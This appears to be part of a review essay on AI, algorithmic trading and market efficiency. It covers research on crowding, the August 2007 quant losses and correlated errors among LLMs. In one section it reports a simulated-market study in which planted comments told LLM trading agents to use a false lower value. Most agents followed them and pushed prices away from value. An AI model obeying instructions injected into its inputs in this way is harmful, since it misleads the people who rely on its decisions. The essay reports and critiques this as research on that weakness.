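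Weller found that when algorithmic trading was higher by one standard deviation, prices contained 9% to 13% less information, up to a month before an earnings announcement. One possible reason is that trading programs detect informed investors' orders and take part of their profit. The study's weak point is its use of share price as an instrument for algorithmic trading. A low share price often follows poor results, and those may themselves change how many people study the company.

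This finding is compatible with the evidence that algorithms speed up pricing. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) found that earnings announcements almost always make the announcing company's share price jump, as they should in an efficient market. But the jump is large only if the price was wrong beforehand. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, the share was priced $8 too low until the report. Someone who sold it the week before got $8 too little, whether the correction then took a second or an hour.

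Lee and Watts studied a randomized experiment, which rules out the objection to Weller's instrument. In October 2016, US regulators raised the tick from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. Algorithmic trading in the first group fell by about 11%. Before earnings reports, more people looked up these companies' filings on the regulator's website, and share prices reflected more of the coming results. The jump ratio fell, and prices reacted no more slowly after the reports. But the larger tick also widened bid-ask spreads and reduced trading volume by about 18%, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not have encouraged the research.

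Data from Toronto point the other way. Garriott and Riordan (2020), in *Trading on Long-Term Information*, followed 307 shares from 2005 to 2015, using records that identify traders by anonymous codes. They looked for investors who repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before earnings surprises. These investors' combined profits grew almost linearly to three billion Canadian dollars, and their trading volume did not trend downward after the financial crisis. Shares with more short-term trading did not have higher jump ratios, even when Garriott and Riordan used Weller's instrument.

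Yet 80% of the price adjustment in Toronto came only in the week of the report and the week after. Garriott and Riordan think informed investors hid their trades. These investors spread their buying over weeks, used mostly limit orders and traded when uninformed trading was most volatile. A high jump ratio could then mean that investors did the research but concealed it well, rather than that they did too little. The steady profits are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the study selected investors for having been right, which would exclude those who gave up on research.

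### Whether prices predict earnings better than they used to

If algorithms had discouraged research on a large scale, share prices should have become worse at predicting companies' earnings years ahead. Bai, Philippon and Savov tested this for US companies and, according to Dugast and Foucault, found that prices had become more informative for companies in the S&P 500 index but less informative for US shares as a whole. Bai and co-authors attributed the decline to changes in the kinds of companies listed. Dugast and Foucault suggest that cheap raw signals may have contributed.

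*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) cites Bai and co-authors, and later work by Farboodi and co-authors, as evidence that machine learning can make prices more informative. The result for the S&P 500 counts against the claim that technology has reduced research everywhere, since programs trade these shares heavily. It doesn't contradict Weller, who studied the month before an earnings report, because prices could be slower to anticipate next quarter's earnings and still predict earnings three years ahead better than before. Measures of how well prices predict earnings also change when companies become more volatile, even if investors do the same amount of research.

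Less informative prices would also matter outside the stock market, because managers learn from their own companies' share prices. In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that when algorithmic trading was heavier, companies' investment responded less to their share prices and their later operating performance was worse. Yan attributes this to algorithms crowding out research, which leaves managers less to learn from the price.

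### Language models also make deep research cheaper

All these market studies use data from before ChatGPT, and LLMs differ from earlier trading programs in which signals they make cheaper. A high-frequency algorithm makes only the raw signal cheaper. An LLM can also make the processed signal cheaper, because it can both rate a headline and compare ten years of a company's filings with its competitors' filings. In Dugast and Foucault's model, a cheaper processed signal makes the later price more accurate or leaves its accuracy unchanged. The effect of LLMs therefore depends on whether they lower the cost of the raw signal or the processed signal more. Programs could already rate headlines for almost nothing, but reviewing thousands of filings used to take large teams of analysts, as Simonian (2026) notes in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*. By that comparison, LLMs should lower the cost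 of the processed signal more.

Such work was also still profitable, at least on paper. As the previous section described, Lehner and Lopez-Lira found that share prices between 2021 and 2025 did not reflect some of the information that an LLM could gather from public text.

But Simonian lists several things that LLMs still cannot access, including proprietary data, personal networks and experienced investors' judgement of a company's managers. For an analyst who phones suppliers, an LLM's report on the public filings is now the raw signal. It arrives sooner and costs less than the calls, and its reliability is probably above the 0.29 threshold. If the calls mostly confirm what is in the filings, the model implies that fewer funds will pay for them. If they uncover facts unrelated to the filings, they keep most of their value even after others have traded on the filings.

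Easier access to data can also change what analysts study. *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, by Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, models analysts who divide their effort between short-term and long-term earnings. When short-term information becomes easier to obtain, their short-term forecasts improve, but their long-term forecasts may get worse.

Other recent theory is more favourable to cheap data. Dugast and Foucault (2025), in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, model asset managers who search through data for predictors of what a share will pay. More data improves the best predictors available. Managers may then search less hard, because they find acceptable predictors sooner. Even so, prices in the model always become more informative. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, predict that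 traders will do too much research. As information gets cheaper, traders in their model spend more on it than is good for them as a group, and trade on it too heavily. This waste is a social cost, but it need not make prices less accurate.

Gufler and colleagues simulated reinforcement-learning programs trading in a market based on data for ten US shares. The programs made returns less predictable from public information, which is a gain in efficiency, but a smaller one than fully rational traders would have achieved. Each program learned partly by making experimental trades, which added noise to the prices the others were learning from. None of the traders could pay to discover anything new, so the simulation tests only how well programs react to public signals and prices.

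### When testing a signal costs more than finding it

Simonian argues in a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, that with AI, finding a possible signal now costs almost nothing, but finding out whether it is real is still expensive. If an investor tests 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will appear to work. Investors who trade on these false signals push prices away from value, and those who can tell real signals from false ones earn the profit that used to go to people with better information.

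Statisticians have long known how to correct for multiple tests, but the correction can require decades more data when returns are noisy. A real signal with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, tested on its own, would need about 16 years of returns to reach the usual t-statistic of 2. If it is one of 10,000 candidates, the strictest standard correction requires a t-statistic of about 4.6, which would take more than 80 years. An investor who applies that correction will reject most of the real signals along with nearly all the false ones.

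Simonian concludes that cheap analysis may make some markets less efficient. Grossman and Stiglitz's model gives a reason to doubt this. In that model, extra noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and prices end up exactly as informative as before. Trading on false signals could attract careful investors in the same way. But in the model, traders know whether they are informed. In practice, someone who finds a false pattern in 20 years of data may believe it is real, and a careful investor may need years to be confident that it is not.

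LLMs make this worse because developers keep updating them. By the time a fund has enough live results to judge a signal, the model that produced it may have changed. Simonian therefore doubts whether investors can validate such signals unless they keep the model fixed, which a fund can do by storing its own copy of an open model. If the model's training text also ends early enough, as with the dated models in the previous section, the fund can test it on years of past returns straight away, but it would then be trading with an older model than its competitors use.

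## Crowding: too many investors on one signal

Crowding means that many investors hold or enter the same positions, so each one's profit and ability to exit depend on what the others do. A signal that is real and passes every statistical test can still lose money if too many investors trade on it. *Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) points out that asset managers try to differ from their competitors but often build their portfolios on correlated signals.

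Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) call a strategy crowded when too many investors follow it for the available liquidity or the usual turnover. The number that is too many therefore depends on how heavily the shares trade. Fifteen funds holding 100,000 shares each do not crowd a stock that trades 50 million shares a day. If only 300,000 shares trade daily, the funds' combined 1.5 million shares equal five full days of trading, and the funds cannot all sell quickly.

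Crowding can make a price wrong even when the signal is right and no investor is mistaken. Models that make the same error also lead investors into the same trade, but in that case the signal is wrong from the start.

### Fifteen traders where ten would do

Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, asked whether markets become more efficient as professionals take over more of the trading. He had doubts, partly because a trader following a quantitative strategy cannot know in real time how many others are using it or how much they have bought, and so cannot tell how much of the mispricing is left.

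If every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by one cent, moving the $100 share to its $110 value takes net buying of one million shares. Suppose a signal indicates that the share is too cheap, but not by how much. Ten traders usually act on this signal, and each has learned to buy 100,000 shares. This time fifteen traders act on it, buying 1.5 million shares and pushing the price to $115, although the signal was correct.

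If only five traders buy, the price stops at $105 and half the gap to $110 remains. If five and fifteen buyers are equally likely, the price averages $110 but is wrong by $5 every time. More traders don't necessarily reduce the error. If each trader expects 100 participants and buys 10,000 shares, but either 50 or 150 trade, the price still ends at $105 or $115.

A trader who knew that the share was worth $110 would stop buying at that price. Stein's argument therefore applies to strategies without an anchor, in which traders have no independent estimate of value. The standard example is momentum, which means buying shares that have recently risen. Chincarini and colleagues note that the price doesn't warn momentum traders when a share becomes too expensive. Their own buying pushes the price up, which strengthens the signal. Buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings is self-correcting,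 because the purchases make the shares less cheap.

AI-assisted signals can come with or without an anchor, meaning a price at which to stop buying. GPT-4's headline ratings in the study by Lopez-Lira and Tang had none. They predicted the most drift in small companies, where a few funds are enough to form a crowd. An LLM that estimates what a share is worth gives its users a reason to stop buying at that price, provided the estimate is reasonably accurate.

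Researchers can partly reconstruct the size of a crowd afterwards. Hanson and Sunderam (2013), in *The Growth and Limits of Arbitrage*, inferred the amount of capital in quantitative strategies from short interest, the number of shares investors have sold short. If investors increasingly short the shares that a momentum strategy would short, more money is probably following that strategy. Short-interest figures come out with a delay, so they are little use to a trader choosing an order size now.

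### Getting in and getting out

Crowding on entry reduces profits. When ten traders buy, they pay $105 on average, and each makes $500,000 once the price settles at $110. When fifteen buy one after another, the first ten still make $500,000 each if they hold until the price settles back to $110. The last five pay $112.50 on average and lose $250,000 each. Traders therefore benefit from buying sooner than others, even when their speed doesn't make the final price more accurate.

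If the traders expect a crowd, they may each buy less. The price then stays near $110, but each trader earns a smaller excess return. This is an improvement for the market, since profits shrink because the price has moved closer to value. A falling return on a popular signal may therefore just reflect more accurate pricing, and is no evidence of fragility.

Crowding can do damage when traders sell, even if the stock is correctly priced. Suppose ten traders each hold 100,000 shares of a stock priced at $110. One of them loses money on mortgage bonds and sells its shares to raise cash. The price falls by $1, and the other nine each lose $100,000 on paper, although nothing about the company has changed. Those who trade with borrowed money may then have to sell as well.

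### Returns after publication

Academic publication is a useful test of crowding on entry because it makes a signal available to every investor at a known date. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict US share returns. It compared the return on each variable during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

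Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower in the period before publication and 58% lower after it. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would on average have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

Selection explains some of the decline. Researchers are more likely to publish patterns that look strong, and some of those look strong by luck. The luck doesn't continue past the original sample, so returns fall as soon as the sample ends, before most investors have heard of the result. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some investors may already have been trading on early drafts. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signal from the publication. Returns on a published signal also became more correlated with returns on other published signals, as one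 would expect if the same investors had started trading them all.

Falling trading costs are another possible explanation for the decline. Over the decades in the study, they made any known pattern cheaper to exploit, so some signals would have weakened even if nobody had published them. Risk is a less likely explanation, because a return that compensates investors for a real risk should not shrink after publication. But risk may explain some of the 42% of returns that remained.

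These results cover signals from academic research in general, and most of the data predate modern AI. They support the claim that competition weakens signals, but they cannot show whether AI has sped this up.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The best-studied crowded exit also predates language models. It happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses. Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short others of equal value so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little effect on them.

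Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the difference. The strategy makes money when prices reverse and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do when somebody sells a large portfolio over several days.

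| August 2007 | Simulated strategy, no leverage | Simulated strategy, 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund holds $4 of shares and has sold short another $4 for each dollar of its own capital. With that leverage, the strategy lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days, then made most of it back on Friday. Without leverage, its return for the whole week was an unremarkable −0.43%. But a fund that had cut its positions by Thursday evening locked in its losses and missed much of the rebound.

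The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Khandani and Lo, reported that Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. The index returns and share prices are actual market data, but Khandani and Lo simulate the strategy's daily returns from those prices and assume its leverage.

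Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large market-neutral portfolio was sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Funds that had used similar methods, historical data and commercial risk models held many of the same shares, and they lost money as the sales moved prices. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general sell-off cannot explain the first losses. Friday's rebound suggests that prices had moved because somebody needed to sell, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. No fund has confirmed this explanation, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative.

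Their follow-up with records of individual trades, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), strengthens the case. They tested how well five common stock-picking criteria, including low price relative to book value and recent price momentum, explained which shares traded most heavily. The criteria explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between shares in early August, but never more than 5% before July. One would expect this if funds were selling portfolios built on such criteria.

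The trade records also suggest that the selling began earlier. Khandani and Lo identified one burst on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They infer that, starting on 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew capital, which increased the price impact of further sales.

The exit was probably worse because so many investors had entered the same trades. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs in 1995, but only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology, smaller price steps on the exchanges and lower volatility. A fund would have needed leverage of about 9:1 in 2007 to match what it had earned with 2:1 in 1998. Shrinking returns can therefore increase fragility if investors borrow more to compensate. The same simulated strategy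 showed little sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble.

Khandani and Lo first assumed that people inside the funds knew what had happened, but in their follow-up they suggested that the participants may not have been fully aware of the wider situation they were trading in. This is the problem Stein described. Each fund could see its own positions and the prices, but not how many others would have to sell the same shares.

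Quantitative equity funds had another run of losses in June and July 2025, which built up over weeks while shares that many funds had sold short rallied. Crowding could explain this, because a fund that closes a short position has to buy the share back, which raises the price for every other fund with the same position. But a rally started by other investors would also have hurt these funds. Outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart without seeing the funds' positions, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of crowding and even weaker evidence about those of AI.

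### The half-life of a signal

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, try to put a number on how much faster signals wear out when investors use AI. They define a signal's half-life as the time in which a newly discovered pattern loses half its excess return:

h(φ) = ln 2 / [θ + δ(φ)]

The share of institutions that use AI to produce signals is φ (phi). The rate at which the signal would fade without AI is θ (theta), and δ (delta) is the extra decay from AI-assisted trading. Meng and Chen set

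δ(φ) = Nφρa / λ(φ)

where N is the number of institutions, ρ (rho) the correlation between the signals of different AI users, a how aggressively they trade and λ the price impact. If the AI users' signals are unrelated (ρ = 0), δ is zero and AI makes no difference to the half-life.

According to Meng and Chen, the half-life has fallen from 5–7 years before AI to 18 months today. The pre-AI figure comes from their choice of θ, 0.012 a month, which they base on McLean and Pontiff's work. It gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.012, or about 58 months. A half-life of 18 months requires a total decay rate of 0.693 / 18, or 0.0385 a month, which leaves 0.0265 for δ.

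Meng and Chen derive δ from a half-life of 18 months, which their list of parameters describes as the realized half-life of new signals in 2020–2024. Calculating 18 months from that δ therefore cannot confirm the figure. Their simulated fund returns cannot confirm it either, because they calibrated those returns to the same shortening of half-lives.

An 18-month half-life would also be very hard to measure with five years of data, because a signal with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns just to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

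The paper's value for φ is also uncertain. It uses 0.7 for current AI adoption and infers this from the growing similarity of institutional portfolios, which is one of the things AI adoption is supposed to explain. It also uses 0.7 for 2010 when discussing that May's stock market crash, counting algorithmic trading in general, but elsewhere it puts AI adoption below 0.2 until about 2012.

The formula has two further problems:

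- Meng and Chen write that each additional AI user shortens the half-life at an increasing rate, but the formula implies the opposite. If δ grows in proportion to adoption, raising φ from 0 to 0.35 cuts the half-life from 58 months to about 27. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.7 cuts it only from 27 months to 18. Most of the effect would come from the early adopters.
- Dividing by λ means that signals fade more slowly when each trade moves the price further. For a given amount of trading it should be the other way round, because a larger price impact closes the gap sooner.

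These objections don't refute the general idea that mispricing should disappear sooner if more investors trade on correlated signals. The declining return on the GPT-4 headline strategy is consistent with that idea. But the 18-month figure is an assumption, so investors should not treat it as an estimate of how long their signals will last.

One counterargument is that crowding hurts funds that imitate others, so they have good reason to look for signals that nobody else uses. Meng and Chen reply that the best data are available to everyone, that a manager who fails with an unusual model risks their career more than one who fails with a standard model, and that AI lets competitors copy a new signal within days. The events of 2007 lend some support to the point about shared data, since funds that kept their methods secret still ended up with overlapping portfolios. Meng and Chen don't measure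 how fast competitors copy signals with AI.

### Whether portfolios are becoming more alike

If AI leads investors to the same trades, their portfolios should become more similar. US regulators require investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares to report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. Meng and Chen use 99.5 million of these reported holdings, from 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024.

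The similarity score compares the weights of two portfolios. It is 1 if the portfolios are identical and 0 if they have no stocks in common. If two funds each put half their money in Apple and the other half in different companies, they score 0.5.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* reports that average similarity rose by 42%, from 0.21 to 0.30. That figure comes from simulated portfolios that Meng and Chen calibrated to the filings. In a companion paper they analysed the filings themselves, and the rise was much smaller:

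| | Simulated portfolios, 2013–2024 | Actual filings, 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, earlier | 0.21 | 0.089 |
| Average similarity, later | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Increase | 42% | 12% |

The companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), covers managers with at least $500 million and compares the period up to September 2016 with the period after it. The different years and the minimum size could explain part of the discrepancy. But a simulation that produces more than twice the actual level of similarity is poor evidence of a trend. The actual filings do show a trend. Besides the 12% rise, the average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings increased from 37.7% to 51.9%.

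Similarity can rise without any change in how investors choose shares. If Apple's share price doubles while the prices of the two funds' other holdings stay the same, Apple goes from half of each portfolio to two-thirds, and the similarity score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although neither fund has traded. Large technology companies came to make up much more of the US market over these years. Index funds, which hold every company in an index in proportion to its size, also grew.

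To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen looked for a characteristic that made some managers more likely to adopt it. They used the proportion of each manager's 2013–2015 portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, combined with the later trend in similarity among other managers. They call this proportion "technology receptivity", but it mainly measures how much a manager's portfolio already overlapped with other managers' portfolios. Portfolios with a high proportion of popular securities would become more alike when those securities rose in price, whether or not their managers used AI.

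To try to rule this out, Meng and Chen controlled for index investing and for holdings of the largest companies. The relationship held among managers with no index-tracking money. It largely disappeared in tests that replaced AI with other fashionable topics such as blockchain. These checks make the AI explanation more plausible, but Meng and Chen regard the causal evidence as only suggestive.

They also report a correlation of 0.55 between yearly similarity and the number of US company filings that mention AI. The filings come from companies of all kinds, so they are a rough guide to what investment managers do. With at most twelve yearly observations, this correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Two series that both rise over a decade will also often be correlated even if neither affects the other.

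Form 13F also omits most short positions and shows holdings only at the end of each quarter, so it misses much of what matters for crowding. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated replaced its positions every day and held half of them short, so quarterly filings would have revealed almost nothing about the crowd in 2007. They also reveal almost nothing about funds that trade on headlines today.

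A stronger test would compare the trades of funds that adopted an LLM with those of similar funds that did not, before and after the model came out. Meng and Chen outline a version of this test that uses quarterly returns and holdings and the release dates of GPT-3, ChatGPT and later models. So far they give only the results they expect.

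## Shared errors: AI models that are wrong together

A shared error is a mistake in the signal itself that many users make at the same time, whereas crowding can happen even when the signal is right.

Suppose again that news makes a $100 share worth $110. Five funds each use a different model to value the share and get $106, $108, $110, $112 and $114. Four of the valuations are wrong, but their average is right. If the valuations are instead $117, $118, $118, $118 and $119, they are closer together but all too high. Funds that trust them keep buying above $110, and the price stays too high until enough investors with better estimates sell.

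Agreement among models does no harm by itself. If a stock is worth $110 and five models all estimate $110, their users move the price to the correct level sooner. Prices stay wrong only when the models err in the same direction. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know the right answer, which is possible in a simulation or a quiz but rarely in a stock market.

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier judges who err independently would.

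### Why more models help so little

Suppose N models each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, leaving a floor of ρσ². There is no floor if the errors are independent, since ρ is then zero, but if ρ is 1, a thousand models are no better than one.

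Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both quantities for a group of LLMs making trading decisions. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. With those figures, the formula gives:

| Number of models averaged | Variance with ρ = 0.48 | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
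| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Adding a second model achieves half of the largest possible reduction in variance. Even with unlimited models, the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by only about 31%, from 0.145 to 0.100.

The formula also assumes that each model's errors average out to zero over many shares. If every model overvalues every share by 5%, that bias adds to the floor, and averaging does not reduce it.

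### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues, who include Andrew Lo from the studies of August 2007, gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its five orders. They then split each model's order into two parts:

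order = λ × (value − price) + residual

Here λ measures how strongly a model trades against mispricing. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the first part is the buying explained by the $20 gap. This buying helps correct the price, so it is good for models to agree on it. The residual is everything else, such as extra buying because the price has been rising or because an analyst sounded optimistic.

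The residuals were correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Across the 21 possible pairs, the two models' average score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam-style benchmark, explained 58% of the variation in correlation (a t-statistic of 4.88). Their average score on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on users' votes, explained 47% (3.94). Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a fund that adds a second vendor's model may gain less diversity than it expects.

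The link to capability is less certain than these t-statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are not independent observations. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlations even if the underlying tendencies were the same. Averaging five answers removes only some of this noise.

A shared residual is not always a shared error. For example, two models that both trade less when volatility is high have correlated residuals, but both may be acting sensibly. Ross and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the residual "non-corrective".

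The study shows that ρ rises with capability, but it does not show that the floor, ρσ², also rises, so it does not establish that better models create more risk. A better model may have a smaller σ² as well as a larger ρ. If ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor drops from 0.009 to 0.006.

### A simulated market of LLM traders

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share. The share's value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, agents based on one model trade alongside "noise traders", programs that place random orders.

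When the agents saw a reasonably accurate estimate of the value, having more of them always made prices more accurate. In a market made up entirely of LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the highest benchmark scores of the three, but its gap was the largest because it traded most cautiously against mispricing.

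The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read in every round. All eight said the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. Prices were now further from value when there were more LLM agents. With LLM agents only, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders only. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price towards value. With the misleading comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

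The design makes much of this result unsurprising. The comments contained an instruction, the agents largely followed it, and nobody in the market knew the true value and could trade against them. People who received the same false valuation would also err together, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of shared information and provides little evidence about shared training. The researchers ran each condition only three to five times. They note that a real market, with many related shares and traders who adapt, could dampen or amplify the effect.

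### Errors on questions with known answers

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

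The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share faulty reasoning. Spiro measures an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster misses in the same direction. Two people who give each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake.

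*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement is expected, because many models fail on the same hard questions. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), covered more than 350 models. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. The difference is large, but part of it may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

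One cause of shared errors seems to be the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model from before and after preference optimization, a training stage that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. On quiz questions about common misconceptions, the correlation between the errors of identical copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times its size.

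The same researchers had ten copies of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on the answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The betting market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy, and using 40 copies did not help.

### Three models that nearly always recommend buying

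*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) uses data on real shares. From February to November 2026, a program asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology. It recorded each call as it came in, so look-ahead bias is not a concern.

All three models gave a Buy or Sell call for the same share on the same date 189 times. Of these, 97.0% were unanimous Buys in calm markets and 95.6% were after a fall in the Nasdaq-100 index. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so by the calculation above the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached.

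The correlation of 0.96 follows almost automatically from the models' unanimity. Zhang counts a Buy as correct if the share price is higher about a month later, so three models that all recommend buying a share are always right or wrong together, however good their reasoning. Three analysts would also err together if they all recommended a share for good reasons and bad news then hit it.

The models' accuracy is better evidence of a shared bias. In calm markets, all of Claude's calls and 97% of Gemini's were Buys. Claude's calls were right 48.1% of the time and Gemini's 49.7%, though 53.2% of all the share-and-date pairs in the sample were followed by a gain. Both models therefore did slightly worse than picking from those pairs at random.

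But the unanimity figures exclude advice to hold, so they miss a common kind of disagreement, where one fund would buy or sell while another holds. For more than 900 of Claude's 1,109 Buy or Sell calls, at least one of the other two models recommended neither. DeepSeek also recommended selling much more often than Claude did, in 27.5% of its calls compared with 1.8%.

The sample covers one sell-off and a list of shares that Zhang chose. Zhang's own calls on the same shares were 830 Buys and three Sells, so optimism about them was not limited to AI.

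### The minority game

Some trading profits depend on doing what others are not doing, such as buying a stock before most other investors do. The minority game is a simple model of this. In every round, an odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. Any rule that most players follow will fail, because it puts them on the more popular side.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 LLM agents play the game. Winners gained a point, losers lost one, and every agent could see which side had won the last three rounds. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage was gone with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points a round less than the Flash-Lite agents.

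The researchers' theory explains why the advantage can disappear so early. Suppose each Flash-Lite agent leans slightly towards one side and picks it with probability ½ + ε (epsilon), while each Pro agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If f is the share of Pro agents, the two groups cancel out when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, or

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above that share, the Pro agents make their own side the majority. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts f* at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. In their measurements, the advantage vanished at a share of 0.13. A more reliable model has a higher q and therefore a lower f*, so fewer copies of it are enough to make their side the majority.

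This was a pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs per setting. The lone Pro agent's advantage has a standard error of 0.13 and could easily be chance. The loss with six agents was larger and appeared in both runs. Unlike a side in this game, a share has a value of its own, so traders can all be right to buy one that is underpriced. The game therefore shows that copies of a model can fail to spread out across the sides, but not that they would all misjudge a company in the same way.

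### Evidence that models disagree

The best evidence against a monoculture in trading comes from Cheng, Hu and Li's *When Machines Disagree* (2026). They gave 133,867 headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024 to six LLMs, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model rated the likely effect on the share price for the next day, week and month, both as good, bad or unknown and on a scale from 0 to 100.

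The ratings varied considerably between models. On the 100-point scale, their standard deviation averaged 8.4 points for the next day and 14.6 for the next week, or 13% and 31% of the average rating. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day and two rated it bad. For the next month, those two rated it good, one of the other four rated it bad, and the remaining three answered "unknown".

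This variation was partly systematic. Models that gave different ratings also tended to name different causes and effects in their explanations, and some models consistently treated certain kinds of news more favourably than other models did.

Disagreement also predicted trading volume and returns. When it was one standard deviation higher, trading volume was about 4.5% higher the next day, and the share's return was 0.12 percentage points lower over the rest of the week and 0.33 points lower over the rest of the month. Cheng and colleagues explain the lower returns with an old theory about short selling. Optimists can always buy, but pessimists who don't own the share may be unable to sell it short, so disagreement leaves the price too high at first. Even diverse errors can therefore keep a price wrong if some investors cannot act on their views.

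It is less clear that the models caused the disagreement among investors, because an ambiguous headline may divide both models and people. However, the link with returns over the following week weakened during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

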